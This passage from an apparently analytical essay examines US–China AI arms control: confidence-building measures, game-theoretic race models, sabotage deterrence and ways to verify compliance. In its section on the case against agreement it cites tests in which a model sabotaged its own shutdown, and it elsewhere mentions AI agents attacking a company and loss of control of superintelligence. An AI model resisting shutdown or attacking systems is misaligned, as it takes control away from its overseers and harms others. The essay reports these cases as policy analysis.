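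For now, she does not regard this as second best. She sees little interest among great powers in new arms control after the end of New START. She points to the familiar problems of detecting cheating and disclosing capabilities, and adds that states hesitate to accept any constraint on AI because they do not yet know how much military advantage it will bring.

Lonergan's historical examples show how a modest communication link can grow. The 1963 hotline led to the 1987 agreement on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. In 2013 the two governments extended the centres' work to cyber crises. On 31 October 2016, eight days before the American election, President Obama used the link to warn Putin about interference in the vote.

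Another of her examples, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, may be the closest model for AI. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close quarters, and some had collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations and use agreed signals, and it barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. It did not limit the size of the fleets or where they sailed. Naval officers from both countries met each year to review incidents, which gave them a regular way to complain without involving their leaders.

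An AI version could require both armed forces to keep autonomous agents out of each other's nuclear command networks and to give notice of large exercises with autonomous weapons. Officers would review incidents every year. Unlike the Shenzhen understanding, it would name particular acts to avoid. Compliance would be harder to check than at sea, where a captain can see a gun turning towards his ship, because the victim of a cyber intrusion cannot tell whether a person approved it.

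Rules of this kind also have a mixed record with China. The United States and China agreed on rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft in 2014, yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. Such rules prevent accidents when both sides want to avoid them, but do little when one side deliberately takes risks to drive the other away.

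Lonergan acknowledges several limits to confidence-building measures. States can easily abandon them, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Negotiating them can also become an end in itself and distract from the security benefits they were meant to bring. They are unlikely to deter a state that wants to attack, though a state that suddenly departs from agreed behaviour may give its rival some warning.

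### Whether these steps lead to restraint

Lonergan's description fits the dialogue and the incident channel, but not the Lima statement. That statement is a restraint because it limits what each country may let AI do in its own forces, though nobody can check whether either complies. The Shenzhen understanding would also be a restraint if the governments wrote it down and China confirmed it.

Smaller steps could replace restraint only if the two governments would otherwise have agreed to something larger, and the specialists quoted on the talks doubt that they would have. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. If they are right, the incident channel has not taken the place of a treaty.

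The Cold War offers only limited evidence that such steps lead to restraint. The hotline agreement was signed less than two months before the test ban, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement one day before SALT I, but neither produced the larger limit, which Washington and Moscow had already been pursuing for years. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers contributed more directly by carrying the notifications that later missile treaties required, so negotiators did not have to create a new system for each treaty.

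The AI channel could help in a similar way, but only if the governments agree on what counts as an incident, collect reports from their companies and appoint people to answer calls. Any later limit on AI agents would need many of the same arrangements.

The record since 2023 gives more reason to fear that announcements will replace this work. The governments agreed to talk, met once, let the talks lapse and then announced an agreement to talk again. The one clear limit they have agreed on covers a decision that neither leader wanted to give to a machine. They could begin to change this by publishing the Shenzhen understanding in both languages, with definitions of "major" and "involved". The understanding would not need ratification, and each president could then order his armed forces to follow it.

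## Whether rivals have reason to agree

Trump and Xi could put the Shenzhen understanding in writing within days, so slow diplomacy is a poor explanation for why they haven't. Kissinger and Allison treated speed as the main obstacle and trusted that talks would reveal shared interests. But if the leading power simply prefers no limits, it would have refused them even if talks had started earlier.

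Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes two situations that rivals might face. In a prisoner's dilemma, two states would both be better off if both held back, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. A treaty that both could enforce would help them. In a game called Deadlock, both would rather race than hold back together, so neither would sign such a treaty.

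Adding risk can turn Deadlock into a dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two unsafe developers earn 2 points each per round and two safe ones earn 1. Over a whole race, two safe players can expect 59 points each and two unsafe players 68, before counting the risk that unsafe players lose everything. Once that risk exceeds 13 per cent, both would do better playing safe, though unsafe play still earns more points in every round.

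### Two rivals, with numbers

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses simple numbers to show why states might race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent people at all intellectual work. In this table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

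Racing gets A 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. A therefore races, B reasons the same way, and they end up with 2 each when they could have had 3 each if both held back.

These numbers leave out accidents. Suppose that one state racing alone has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, such as AI agents disabling both countries' power grids. If both race, the chance is 20 per cent. A disaster leaves each state with −10, which is much worse than losing the race. The average payoffs become:

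| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −1, 2.6 |
| A races | 2.6, −1 | −0.4, −0.4 |

Now A does better by holding back if B does too, but it still prefers to race if B races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a hare. With these numbers, each state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 60 per cent chance that the other will. Diplomacy can help, because a treaty or a period of good behaviour might raise each state's estimate from 50 per cent to 70.

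The outcome depends heavily on the shared risk. If the risk is always twice as high when both states race as when only one does, both will race as long as the risk from one racing alone is below about 7 per cent. Between 7 and 14 per cent, each will do what it expects the other to do. Above 14 per cent, each will hold back even if the other races, so they hardly need a treaty.

The exact percentages come from invented payoffs, but Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same three zones in a more realistic model. Two companies can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Once either company gets ahead of that research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. They race when the risk is low, keep pace with safety research when it is high, and could do either in between. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply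 to the United States and China.

### Cheating and the size of the lead

States are tempted to cheat mainly when the shared risk of an accident is low. If a state racing alone runs a 5 per cent risk, its payoff is 3.3, compared with 3 if both states hold back and 0.8 if both race. If the two agree to hold back, and each will start racing if it catches the other cheating, a state gains by cheating only if its chance of escaping detection is above 88 per cent. With no risk of an accident, that threshold would fall to 50 per cent. States that fear an accident can therefore accept weaker inspections than states that fear only each other.

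How quickly cheating is detected also affects whether rivals have reason to agree. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that a cheater caught quickly might have only an even chance of winning the race that follows, while one caught late could already have a large lead. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that restraint is harder to sustain the longer companies can hide their progress.

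A large lead creates a different problem. If A in the first table were so far ahead that it expected 3.5 points from an open race, leaving B with 0.5, it would prefer the race to an agreement worth 3, even if B kept the agreement perfectly. Better inspections would not change that preference, but A would prefer the agreement again if the race carried more than about a 4 per cent risk of disaster for both sides.

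This assumes that A would lose its lead under the agreement. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume instead that a leader who pauses along with its rival remains the favourite to win later. They model a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in which a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the two states are equal and the winner takes everything, a joint pause is stable in their model once each state would lose at least 1.6 times as much from a disaster as it would gain from a safe victory. If one state has a 73 per cent chance of winning, its threshold falls to 0.4, because it has less need to rush. The weaker state's threshold rises to 2.8, because racing while the leader pauses may be its best chance of winning.

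The two models reach different conclusions about the leader because they differ on how an agreement would affect its lead. A leader has much more reason to sign limits that preserve its position than limits that let others catch up. The weaker state may prefer limits that let it catch up.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, so a pause may be closer than people think. Their evidence is rather dated. Most of it is from 2023 and 2024, including Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

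### The commitment problem

An agreement between equals may fail if one of them expects to fall far behind. Suppose two evenly matched states, A and B, share something worth 100. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of taking all of it and would lose 15 from the fighting either way, so each would end up with 35 on average. B then learns that A will have much stronger AI in a year.

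A promises to leave B with 40. A would keep 60, so both would do better than with 35 each. But in a year B would have perhaps a 10 per cent chance of winning a conflict, worth 10, and would still lose 15 by fighting. It would not resist, so A could take almost everything. B can expect 35 by acting now, which is its better choice if it thinks A will later leave it with less.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can arise even if A is sincere and both sides know everything about each other's forces, because no one can make A keep its promise once A is stronger. A treaty has the same weakness if the side that later takes the lead can break it without being punished.

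B might sabotage data centres, kill researchers or fire missiles at chip factories. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller notes that strategic desperation has led states into disastrous wars, as it did Japan in 1941. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, cites a war game in which states that were behind regularly started military conflicts, though a war game is weak evidence because its players do not have to live with the results.

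China may not see its position this way. Mueller suggests that China might let the Americans build AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. It might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, thinks AGI is unlikely to give any state the power to take everything. To escape nuclear retaliation, the leading state would need a first strike or a missile defence that worked almost perfectly, and it could not test either in realistic conditions. The other side could use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find new ways to deliver its warheads. If Fearon is right, B would keep much more than the example assumes. But B's leaders will act on their own estimate, which may differ from his.

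The contributors also disagree about whether moving quickly makes this worse. Sarah Kreps argues that a fast and open race could be safer because it would shorten the period in which rivals have to guess at each other's capabilities. Miles Brundage thinks the pressure to move quickly is the main danger, since it leads companies and governments to neglect safety. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which seems unlikely between militaries that each hope to gain from secrecy.

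### What the United States might give up

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not destroy or subjugate them after gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lasting ability to get its way by any means. They use "restraint" to mean only this commitment, which would leave the United States free to win the AI race.

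They find two obstacles to making the promise credible. A penalty that looks heavy now might seem trivial to a country that AI had made enormously rich and powerful. Governments also change, so Beijing can learn little from a cautious president's promise about how the next president will act.

Most of the usual ways to show good intentions fail here. Spending a lot of money doesn't prove a government's goodwill, because one planning to dominate its rivals would gladly spend the same to avoid an attack before it was ready. A public promise works only if the punishment for breaking it would outweigh the gains from domination. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and foreign governments might no longer be able to.

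Patell and Guest therefore consider what the United States could give up. Some of their proposals would mean changing laws and procedures:

- The Pentagon would lose the power to limit briefings on its most secret AI-derived weapons to a few people on congressional committees.
- The president would have to consult Congress before a first strike and tell more of its members about covert action.
- The documents that tell American AI models how to behave would include respect for other countries' sovereignty.

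Others are much more drastic, and some depend on technology that does not exist yet:

- The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control. It could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if it broke its promise.
- Its weapons would fire only after an enemy attack.
- A switch would cut the power to its military data centres if it struck first.

Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to the drastic measures today, and far from obvious that it should. For example, an enemy might use deception to trigger the switch and disable American forces. They also concede that their proposals probably would not fully reassure a rival certain that the United States would gain complete dominance and abuse it.

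They offer more hope when a rival is unsure. In the example above, A only has to raise B's estimate above 35, not prove that it will leave B with 40. The less demanding proposals are therefore worth considering, because several together might raise the estimate enough even though none would be convincing alone. But they would reduce the danger of a preventive war without limiting how quickly either country builds AI into its forces, so they answer only part of Kissinger and Allison's concern.

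### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the United States should not want any limits on AI. One of their arguments is that AI is general-purpose. The same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector would find no difference in the model. They say the real competition is over chips, factories, skilled people and electricity, which a country needs for its economy as much as for its weapons, and that treaties that count missiles don't show how to limit these. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that an AI model, Claude, largely wrote the section containing this argument, working from a conversation with one of them.

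They also expect China to cheat, because American law would make companies and agencies comply with a treaty, whereas the Chinese Communist Party could ignore it at home. Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance during the Cold War.

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that limits would favour China, which is behind in advanced models and in the chips that run them. If a treaty slowed the United States while China kept going, the gap would close. Ferguson took China's weaker position as a reason for it to negotiate. Dodge and Hochberg agree that China wants talks, but conclude that Washington should refuse. They argue that it should move as fast as possible and deny China chips, cloud computing, software and talent while the West still controls them. They cite estimates that these advantages have a half-life of five to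 ten years.

The argument about the follower is the most persuasive because it would hold even if China complied. It describes state A with its 3.5 points. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower also races until it catches up, while the leader waits because getting further ahead of safety would endanger its own profits. Dodge and Hochberg's conclusion therefore depends on accidents being unlikely or not very harmful. They do not defend this assumption, and they even give reason to doubt it. They cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and they call controlling the spread of such systems "incredibly important".

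The claim that China "intends to cheat" has less support. Dodge and Hochberg cite China's conduct in trade agreements and other countries' conduct under arms treaties. These examples are reason enough to insist on checking compliance, but they do not show that China would break a limit that also protected China. Their policy also has an enforcement problem. They report that smugglers allegedly moved restricted chips through Singapore and that Chinese organisations sought access to other restricted chips through cloud services.

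AI's general-purpose nature is a strong argument against limits on developing it, but a weaker one against limits on using it. Chlorine is also general-purpose, and the Chemical Weapons Convention bans it as a weapon while letting cities use it to clean drinking water. Similarly, two governments could forbid their AI agents from entering each other's nuclear command networks without limiting the models those agents run on.

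### Trump's refusal to slow down

Trump made a similar case in September 2026. On September 12, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies and governments to slow the advance of AI so that safety work could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI, wins", as WBOI's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports.

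Trump also dismissed the danger, saying that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). A day later he called the warnings a hoax and said robots would not take over the world, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said that rushing to regulate AI would mean losing the race to China.

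A leader who believes that his country is well ahead and that the shared risk is close to zero has no reason to slow down, even under a treaty that both sides could check perfectly. On this evidence, Kissinger and Allison were wrong to treat slow negotiation as the main obstacle to limits on the race itself, because faster diplomacy would not have persuaded Trump.

He made these statements to reporters and on social media, though, and they may overstate his position. Superville and Tang report that he acknowledged a need for some regulation. By Bessent's account, he also agreed with Xi in November that people should be involved in military decisions. He seems to object much more to slowing down than to limits on use. His refusal rests partly on his estimate of the risk, which a serious accident could change.

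### Shared dangers and narrower limits

Both countries have reason to fear accidents, whichever is ahead. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done the same to a Chinese company or ministry.

Both governments also have reason to fear what others could do with AI. Fearon considers this a greater danger than war between major powers, because AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty while they were still racing to build missiles, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

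The common interest is weaker where a government uses the same tools as criminals. Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's finding that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to try to spy on about thirty organisations, and broke into roughly four of them. Beijing is unlikely to welcome rules that would stop this kind of spying along with ordinary hacking. It would give up much less by accepting rules against helping terrorists make a biological virus.

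States can also agree to limit particular uses of AI without restraining the race itself. In the two-state example, a lone racer earned 4 points, one more than under joint restraint. If the agreement covered only one use with little military value, breaking it might earn a state 3.1 points. The minimum risk at which both sides prefer restraint, provided the other complies, would then fall from about 7 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Letting AI launch nuclear weapons probably has little military value, which helps explain why Biden and Xi could reject it.

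Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, make a more ambitious proposal that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example through special hardware or digital watermarks. Companies would join because governments would pay more for approved systems and might shut others out of the market. This might make it possible to limit military AI without limiting the whole economy. But armed forces increasingly want the newest commercial models, as Hegseth's memorandum shows, and a separate military version would take longer to reach them.

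Narrow limits would not satisfy people who want AI development itself to slow down, but they are more likely to be accepted because a leader can sign them and still try to win.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Rivals might restrain each other by threats even if they could not agree on limits. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Kissinger's co-author Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would hold back from building AI that would let it dominate the others because it would expect them to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking its data centres.

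This would avoid some of the problems with treaties. No state would have to trust a promise, and the threat would work even if the leading state preferred no limits. A state that was falling behind might well carry out the threat. Mueller and two colleagues have argued that such a state could accept losing its own AI projects if its rival lost more valuable ones.

But the comparison with nuclear weapons has serious weaknesses. Nuclear powers cannot avoid being vulnerable, because missile defence is so difficult and a few warheads do so much damage. Mueller points out that a state can hide its AI facilities, fortify them or spread them among its allies. A state that protected its own projects well enough could threaten others without fearing the same in return.

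An attack big enough to stop the race could also start the war it was supposed to prevent. A small cyberattack might only delay a project, but crippling the whole American AI industry by force would take large strikes on American soil, which the United States' nuclear arsenal already discourages. Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree widely about how likely states are to attack a rival's AI, and that Hendrycks and his co-authors are among those who think it most likely.

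Covert sabotage also works badly as a warning. The victim may blame a software fault, or blame the wrong country and retaliate against it. And a state cannot avoid projects that would provoke sabotage if it does not know which ones would. Training a larger model might look like routine business to an American company and like a bid for domination to Beijing. The two governments would still have to tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would recognise them, so they would need to negotiate much the same questions as for a treaty.

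## Whether compliance could be checked

To check compliance with an AI treaty, rivals would have to find each other's AI projects and tell permitted ones from forbidden ones. They would also have to find the projects if they relied on threats of sabotage instead of a treaty. Washington and Moscow could check each other's missiles well enough to sign several treaties, but AI lacks most of the features that helped them do so.

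### Missiles and software

A long-range missile is large and expensive and has few civilian uses. Armed forces keep it in a silo, on a submarine or on a heavy vehicle, so satellites can count launchers and a treaty can cap them. Lamberth and Scharre note that under SALT I and the ABM Treaty, each side used its own intelligence gathering to check the other's compliance.

The 1987 missile treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and satellites could not tell them apart because they looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors used a neutron detector to distinguish the missiles by their different sets of warheads. Both governments could accept the reading because any trained expert could repeat the measurement. Fujimoto and Benz think AI has no equivalent yet. Researchers are trying to predict what a model will do from its internal calculations, but their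 methods do not yet produce evidence that specialists would generally accept.

Software is also easy to copy. Inspectors who watch a state dismantle a missile can confirm that the missile is gone, but a state that deletes a model in front of them may have a copy elsewhere. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state could pass an inspection and then change the software in the same weapon. Armies update software so often that a treaty could hardly forbid updates. The same model can also serve both civilians and soldiers, as when Claude was used by ordinary companies and inside Maven.

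### The transparency problem

Inspections can also reveal too much. In a 2020 article that Lamberth and Scharre quote, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that a state has to see enough of its rival's forces to detect cheating, but that what it sees may help it win an arms race or a war. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would also give the inspecting state such an advantage. Two states may then fail to agree on limits that would leave both better off.

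Inspectors could check a cap on missiles by counting them, and the count alone did not help an attacker much. But inspectors would have to study an autonomous weapon's hardware and software to confirm that it could not fire without a person's approval, and in doing so would learn how to jam or deceive it. Harack and colleagues think an adversary could use nearly any detail of a weapon's design to devise countermeasures. They also note that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack him.

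*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that compliance is harder to check for some technologies than others, depending on how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, which exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used. An article in War on the Rocks gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents and may stand in a factory full of trade secrets. It places the computing used to train the most advanced AI between the easy and the hard cases, partly because thousands of chips in one place are at least physical objects.

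As armed forces use AI in more of their work, inspectors who examine it will see more military secrets, so governments will have more reason to keep them out. This is an argument for negotiating soon that Kissinger and Allison did not make. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) therefore recommends keeping AI data centres out of sensitive military sites. A government could do this on its own, without limiting its AI. But the Pentagon's agreements to put commercial models on its classified networks bring civilian and military AI closer together.

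### How many chips a forbidden run would need

Training a large model is probably the easiest activity to check, because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares several proposals, four of which would ban training runs that use more than a fixed number of operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. The ceilings range from 10²⁴ operations to 10²⁷, which is a thousand times more. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or about twenty times the lowest ceiling.

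Suppose China secretly trained a model above one of these ceilings, under the following assumptions:

- Each chip matches Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in training.
- The run lasts 100 days.
- Each chip draws one kilowatt, including its share of the supporting equipment.
- China has 1.12 million such chips, the number that Koopmanschap and Barten take from the research group Epoch AI.

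Each chip would then perform about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days.

| Size of run (operations) | Chips needed | Share of China's chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.03% | 0.3 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 0.3% | 3 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 2.6% | 29 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 26% | 290 MW |

To exceed the highest ceiling, China would have to divert a quarter of its chips from other work for more than three months and power them with the output of a medium-sized power station. Other governments would probably notice. But a run of 10²⁵ operations would use fewer than one chip in 300 and could fit in one ordinary commercial building.

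If Chinese chips were on average half as fast as an H100, the number of chips needed and the shares would double. China could also use fewer chips for longer. With 10,000 chips, it could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days, but a run of 10²⁷ would take almost eight years.

China would find the same limit harder to check in the United States. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. If American companies own 10 million of them, a run of 10²⁷ operations would use only 3 per cent of the American stock.

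### Finding hidden chips

A state can easily show inspectors the data centres it has declared, but it is hard to establish that there are no others. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) considers how the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency might carry over to AI.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of the system. They think inspectors could track new chips because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print them, and three firms supply the special memory the chips need.

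The main clue to a hidden data centre is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers, which look out of place beside such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software that searches satellite images for data centres. The software found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size. This is one study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

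These figures assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Sales records give a rough upper limit on how many chips could be hidden in total. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Under the assumptions above, a million chips could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in a month. That many chips would be hard to hide in one place, but Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that developers will learn to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency. In that case, 29 sites of 10,000 chips could finish the run in 100 days, and each site would be only just large enough for satellites to find.

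The ceiling would also have to keep falling, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that at first took 10²⁷ operations to train would take 10²⁵ a little over four years later. A treaty that lowered its ceiling to match would eventually forbid training runs too small to detect.

An early agreement to limit training would be easier to check than a late one. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would only have to search for chips that were already untracked when the treaty began. Scher and Thiergart urge governments to start tracking chips now, before there is any treaty. They also suggest moving small owners' chips into large data centres, though they admit this may not be politically feasible.

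### Records of computation

Once inspectors have found the chips, they still need to know what the chips are computing. Harack and colleagues describe a way to check this without letting anyone from the other side see the data:

1. While the chips work, a device calculates a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from the data passing between them. The code does not reveal the data, but if someone alters the data later, it will no longer match.
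2. The state being inspected hands over the codes and keeps the data.
3. Inspectors choose parts of the record at random, and the state takes the data for those parts to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard.
4. Computers there compare the data with the codes, check it against the rules and report only whether the state complied.

Inspectors could check a sample of the record of a training run. Suppose a state divides the record into 10,000 parts and falsifies 100 of them. If inspectors check 300 parts, chosen at random after they have received the codes, the chance that they miss every false one is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5 per cent. Sampling would greatly reduce the transparency problem, provided that neither side could tamper with the devices or the neutral data centre, but it would not reveal anything about chips in a secret building.

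*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, recommends combining six methods. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure power use and similar signals. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. If each method had only a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation, and the chances were independent, the six together would catch 95 per cent of violations. However, a secret data centre would escape all three technical methods, and the other three would catch 78 per cent.

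### What exists and what is only a design

Some of the technology for checking compliance is already on sale. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, writes that recent Nvidia chips support confidential computing, which lets two parties run agreed code on secret data and see only the result. The non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated such a check on private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial models. But its designers did not build it to withstand a great power, and he would not trust it to protect state secrets against a determined attack by the United States or China.

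The table combines his assessment with those of Harack and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Method | Current state | Estimated time to build |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and intelligence | In use, but weak for sites below about 10 MW | None |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Familiar from other fields, with uncertain results | Little preparation |
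| Confidential computing | On sale, but unproven against a great power | None for commercial secrets |
| Monitoring devices attached to existing chips | Mostly designs | Perhaps as little as several months of focused work |
| New security features inside chips | Designs | Several years, until enough new chips are in use |
| A full system for checking rules on data centres | A design | A few years of serious effort |
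| Proof of which model a weapon carries | Speculative | Several years, if it works at all |

The estimate of several months for monitoring devices is probably the least reliable. Harack and colleagues themselves say many questions remain about how hard, expensive and slow it would be to install network devices on a large scale. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get round the technical methods until research has made substantial progress.

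Harack and colleagues also judged that states could not check rules on computation in data centres in 2025, but could after five years of serious effort. Their rating of states' ability to check rules on AI weapons rose only from "very limited" to "limited" over the same period. If governments began in January 2027 and took the full five years, they would finish in January 2032, more than three years after Kissinger and Allison's deadline.

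### Human approval of strikes

Limits on use, such as the Shenzhen understanding that people should be involved in military decisions, are much harder to check, because a weapon's use can go from complying with the rule to breaking it without any change to the weapon or its software.

An army could keep a log of who approved each strike, when, and what information they had. Cryptographic commitments could stop anyone from rewriting the log afterwards. Reviewers could then calculate how long each officer spent on each target, which would expose a commander who approved 1,000 an hour. But the army writes the log, and it could use a script to press the approval button every few minutes, producing entries that look genuine. Even an accurate log would not show whether an officer had thought about the target or just agreed with the machine.

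Harack and colleagues discuss letting states keep these logs secret until an operation or even a whole war is over. A review years later could still deter some abuses, but the reviewers might learn things about the army's operations, people and equipment that had nothing to do with the rule. A rival would also have to trust the army during the war itself, when a violation would matter most.

Exercises would show even less. Foreign observers could watch officers approve simulated strikes, but the army could switch to a faster procedure once they left. Realistic exercises would also teach the observers how the army fights.

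Investigators of a suspicious strike might recover the weapon's wreckage and examine its chips. That could show what the weapon was able to do, but not necessarily whether a person had approved the attack. Press investigations of the Minab school strike left AI's role in it unclear.

A treaty could instead require weapons whose onboard computer has no way to fire them. Harack and colleagues think inspectors could technically confirm this, though states may not tolerate the inspection. A computer elsewhere could still send the firing signal in place of a person, but the rule would restrict the weapon by making it depend on a link to its base that an enemy could jam. Lamberth and Scharre suggest regulating features that outsiders can observe, such as a weapon's size, weight or payload. Such limits would be easier to check and would reduce the damage an autonomous weapon could do, but they would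 not ensure that a person was in charge.

### Nuclear command

A nuclear power is unlikely to let a rival inspect the system it would use to order a launch, because inspectors could find weaknesses that would help the rival disable it. To check a promise to keep AI out of launch decisions, rivals would therefore have to rely on the country's declarations and on evidence from how it organises its nuclear forces.

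Each government could declare which steps between a warning and a launch require a person. Its rivals could then look for launch crews who still train and stand duty, funding for those crews, and exercises in which people pass on the orders. If a state abolished its launch crews, a defector or an intercepted message might reveal it.

These signs are better evidence that people are present than that people make the decision. A crew could stay at its post while software did most of the work of interpreting warnings and preparing orders. States can also hide an entire system. Perimeter, the Soviet system for ordering retaliation, became public only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

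Published plans can help in checking compliance, though they also raise suspicions. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American strategy to link sensors and commanders across all the armed forces, with AI sorting the incoming information. One of its five lines of effort is to include nuclear command and communications. This does not give launch decisions to AI, but a Chinese analyst could reasonably ask where AI's role ends. American officials might struggle to answer, since in 2025 the Government Accountability Office was still recommending that the Pentagon develop a way to measure the programme's progress.

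### The claim that verification is almost impossible

Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose any agreement, argue that meaningful verification is "almost impossible against an adversary regime". They are right about model files and largely right about software in weapons, but less convincing about computing time, which depends on chips from a handful of factories. Their own policy of denying chips to China also requires someone to track where chips go.

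But export controls only have to stop chips from reaching China, while a treaty would need inspectors or monitoring devices inside Chinese and American data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten do not consider how the two governments would check each other's enforcement, and they concede that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may stop verification before technical problems do. On the evidence so far, Dodge and Hochberg's claim is too strong for very large training runs but nearly right for how armies use AI.

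States can agree to restraints even when they cannot fully check compliance. Lamberth and Scharre note that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions have no formal inspections, although members must report on the destruction of their stocks. In 1988 Secretary of State George Shultz told senators considering the INF Treaty that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but that the treaty's provisions would get the job done.

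The usual counterexample is the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections and which the Soviet Union secretly broke on a large scale. Harack and colleagues explain that the great powers accepted it partly because they did not expect hidden violations to threaten them seriously. President Nixon is supposed to have said, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." States valued chemical weapons more, and they agreed to ban possession of them only after settling how to verify the ban.

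How much verification states need therefore depends on how much a secret violation could hurt them. A promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions needs little, because a state would gain almost nothing by breaking it. A ceiling on training needs much more, because a state that broke it might gain a decisive lead, but the technical proposals for verifying it are also the most promising. A requirement for human approval of strikes is the most difficult case, because a state that secretly dropped it might fight faster and leave little evidence. Its rivals would have to accept that risk or keep the option of dropping the requirement too.

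## What an agreement in time would require

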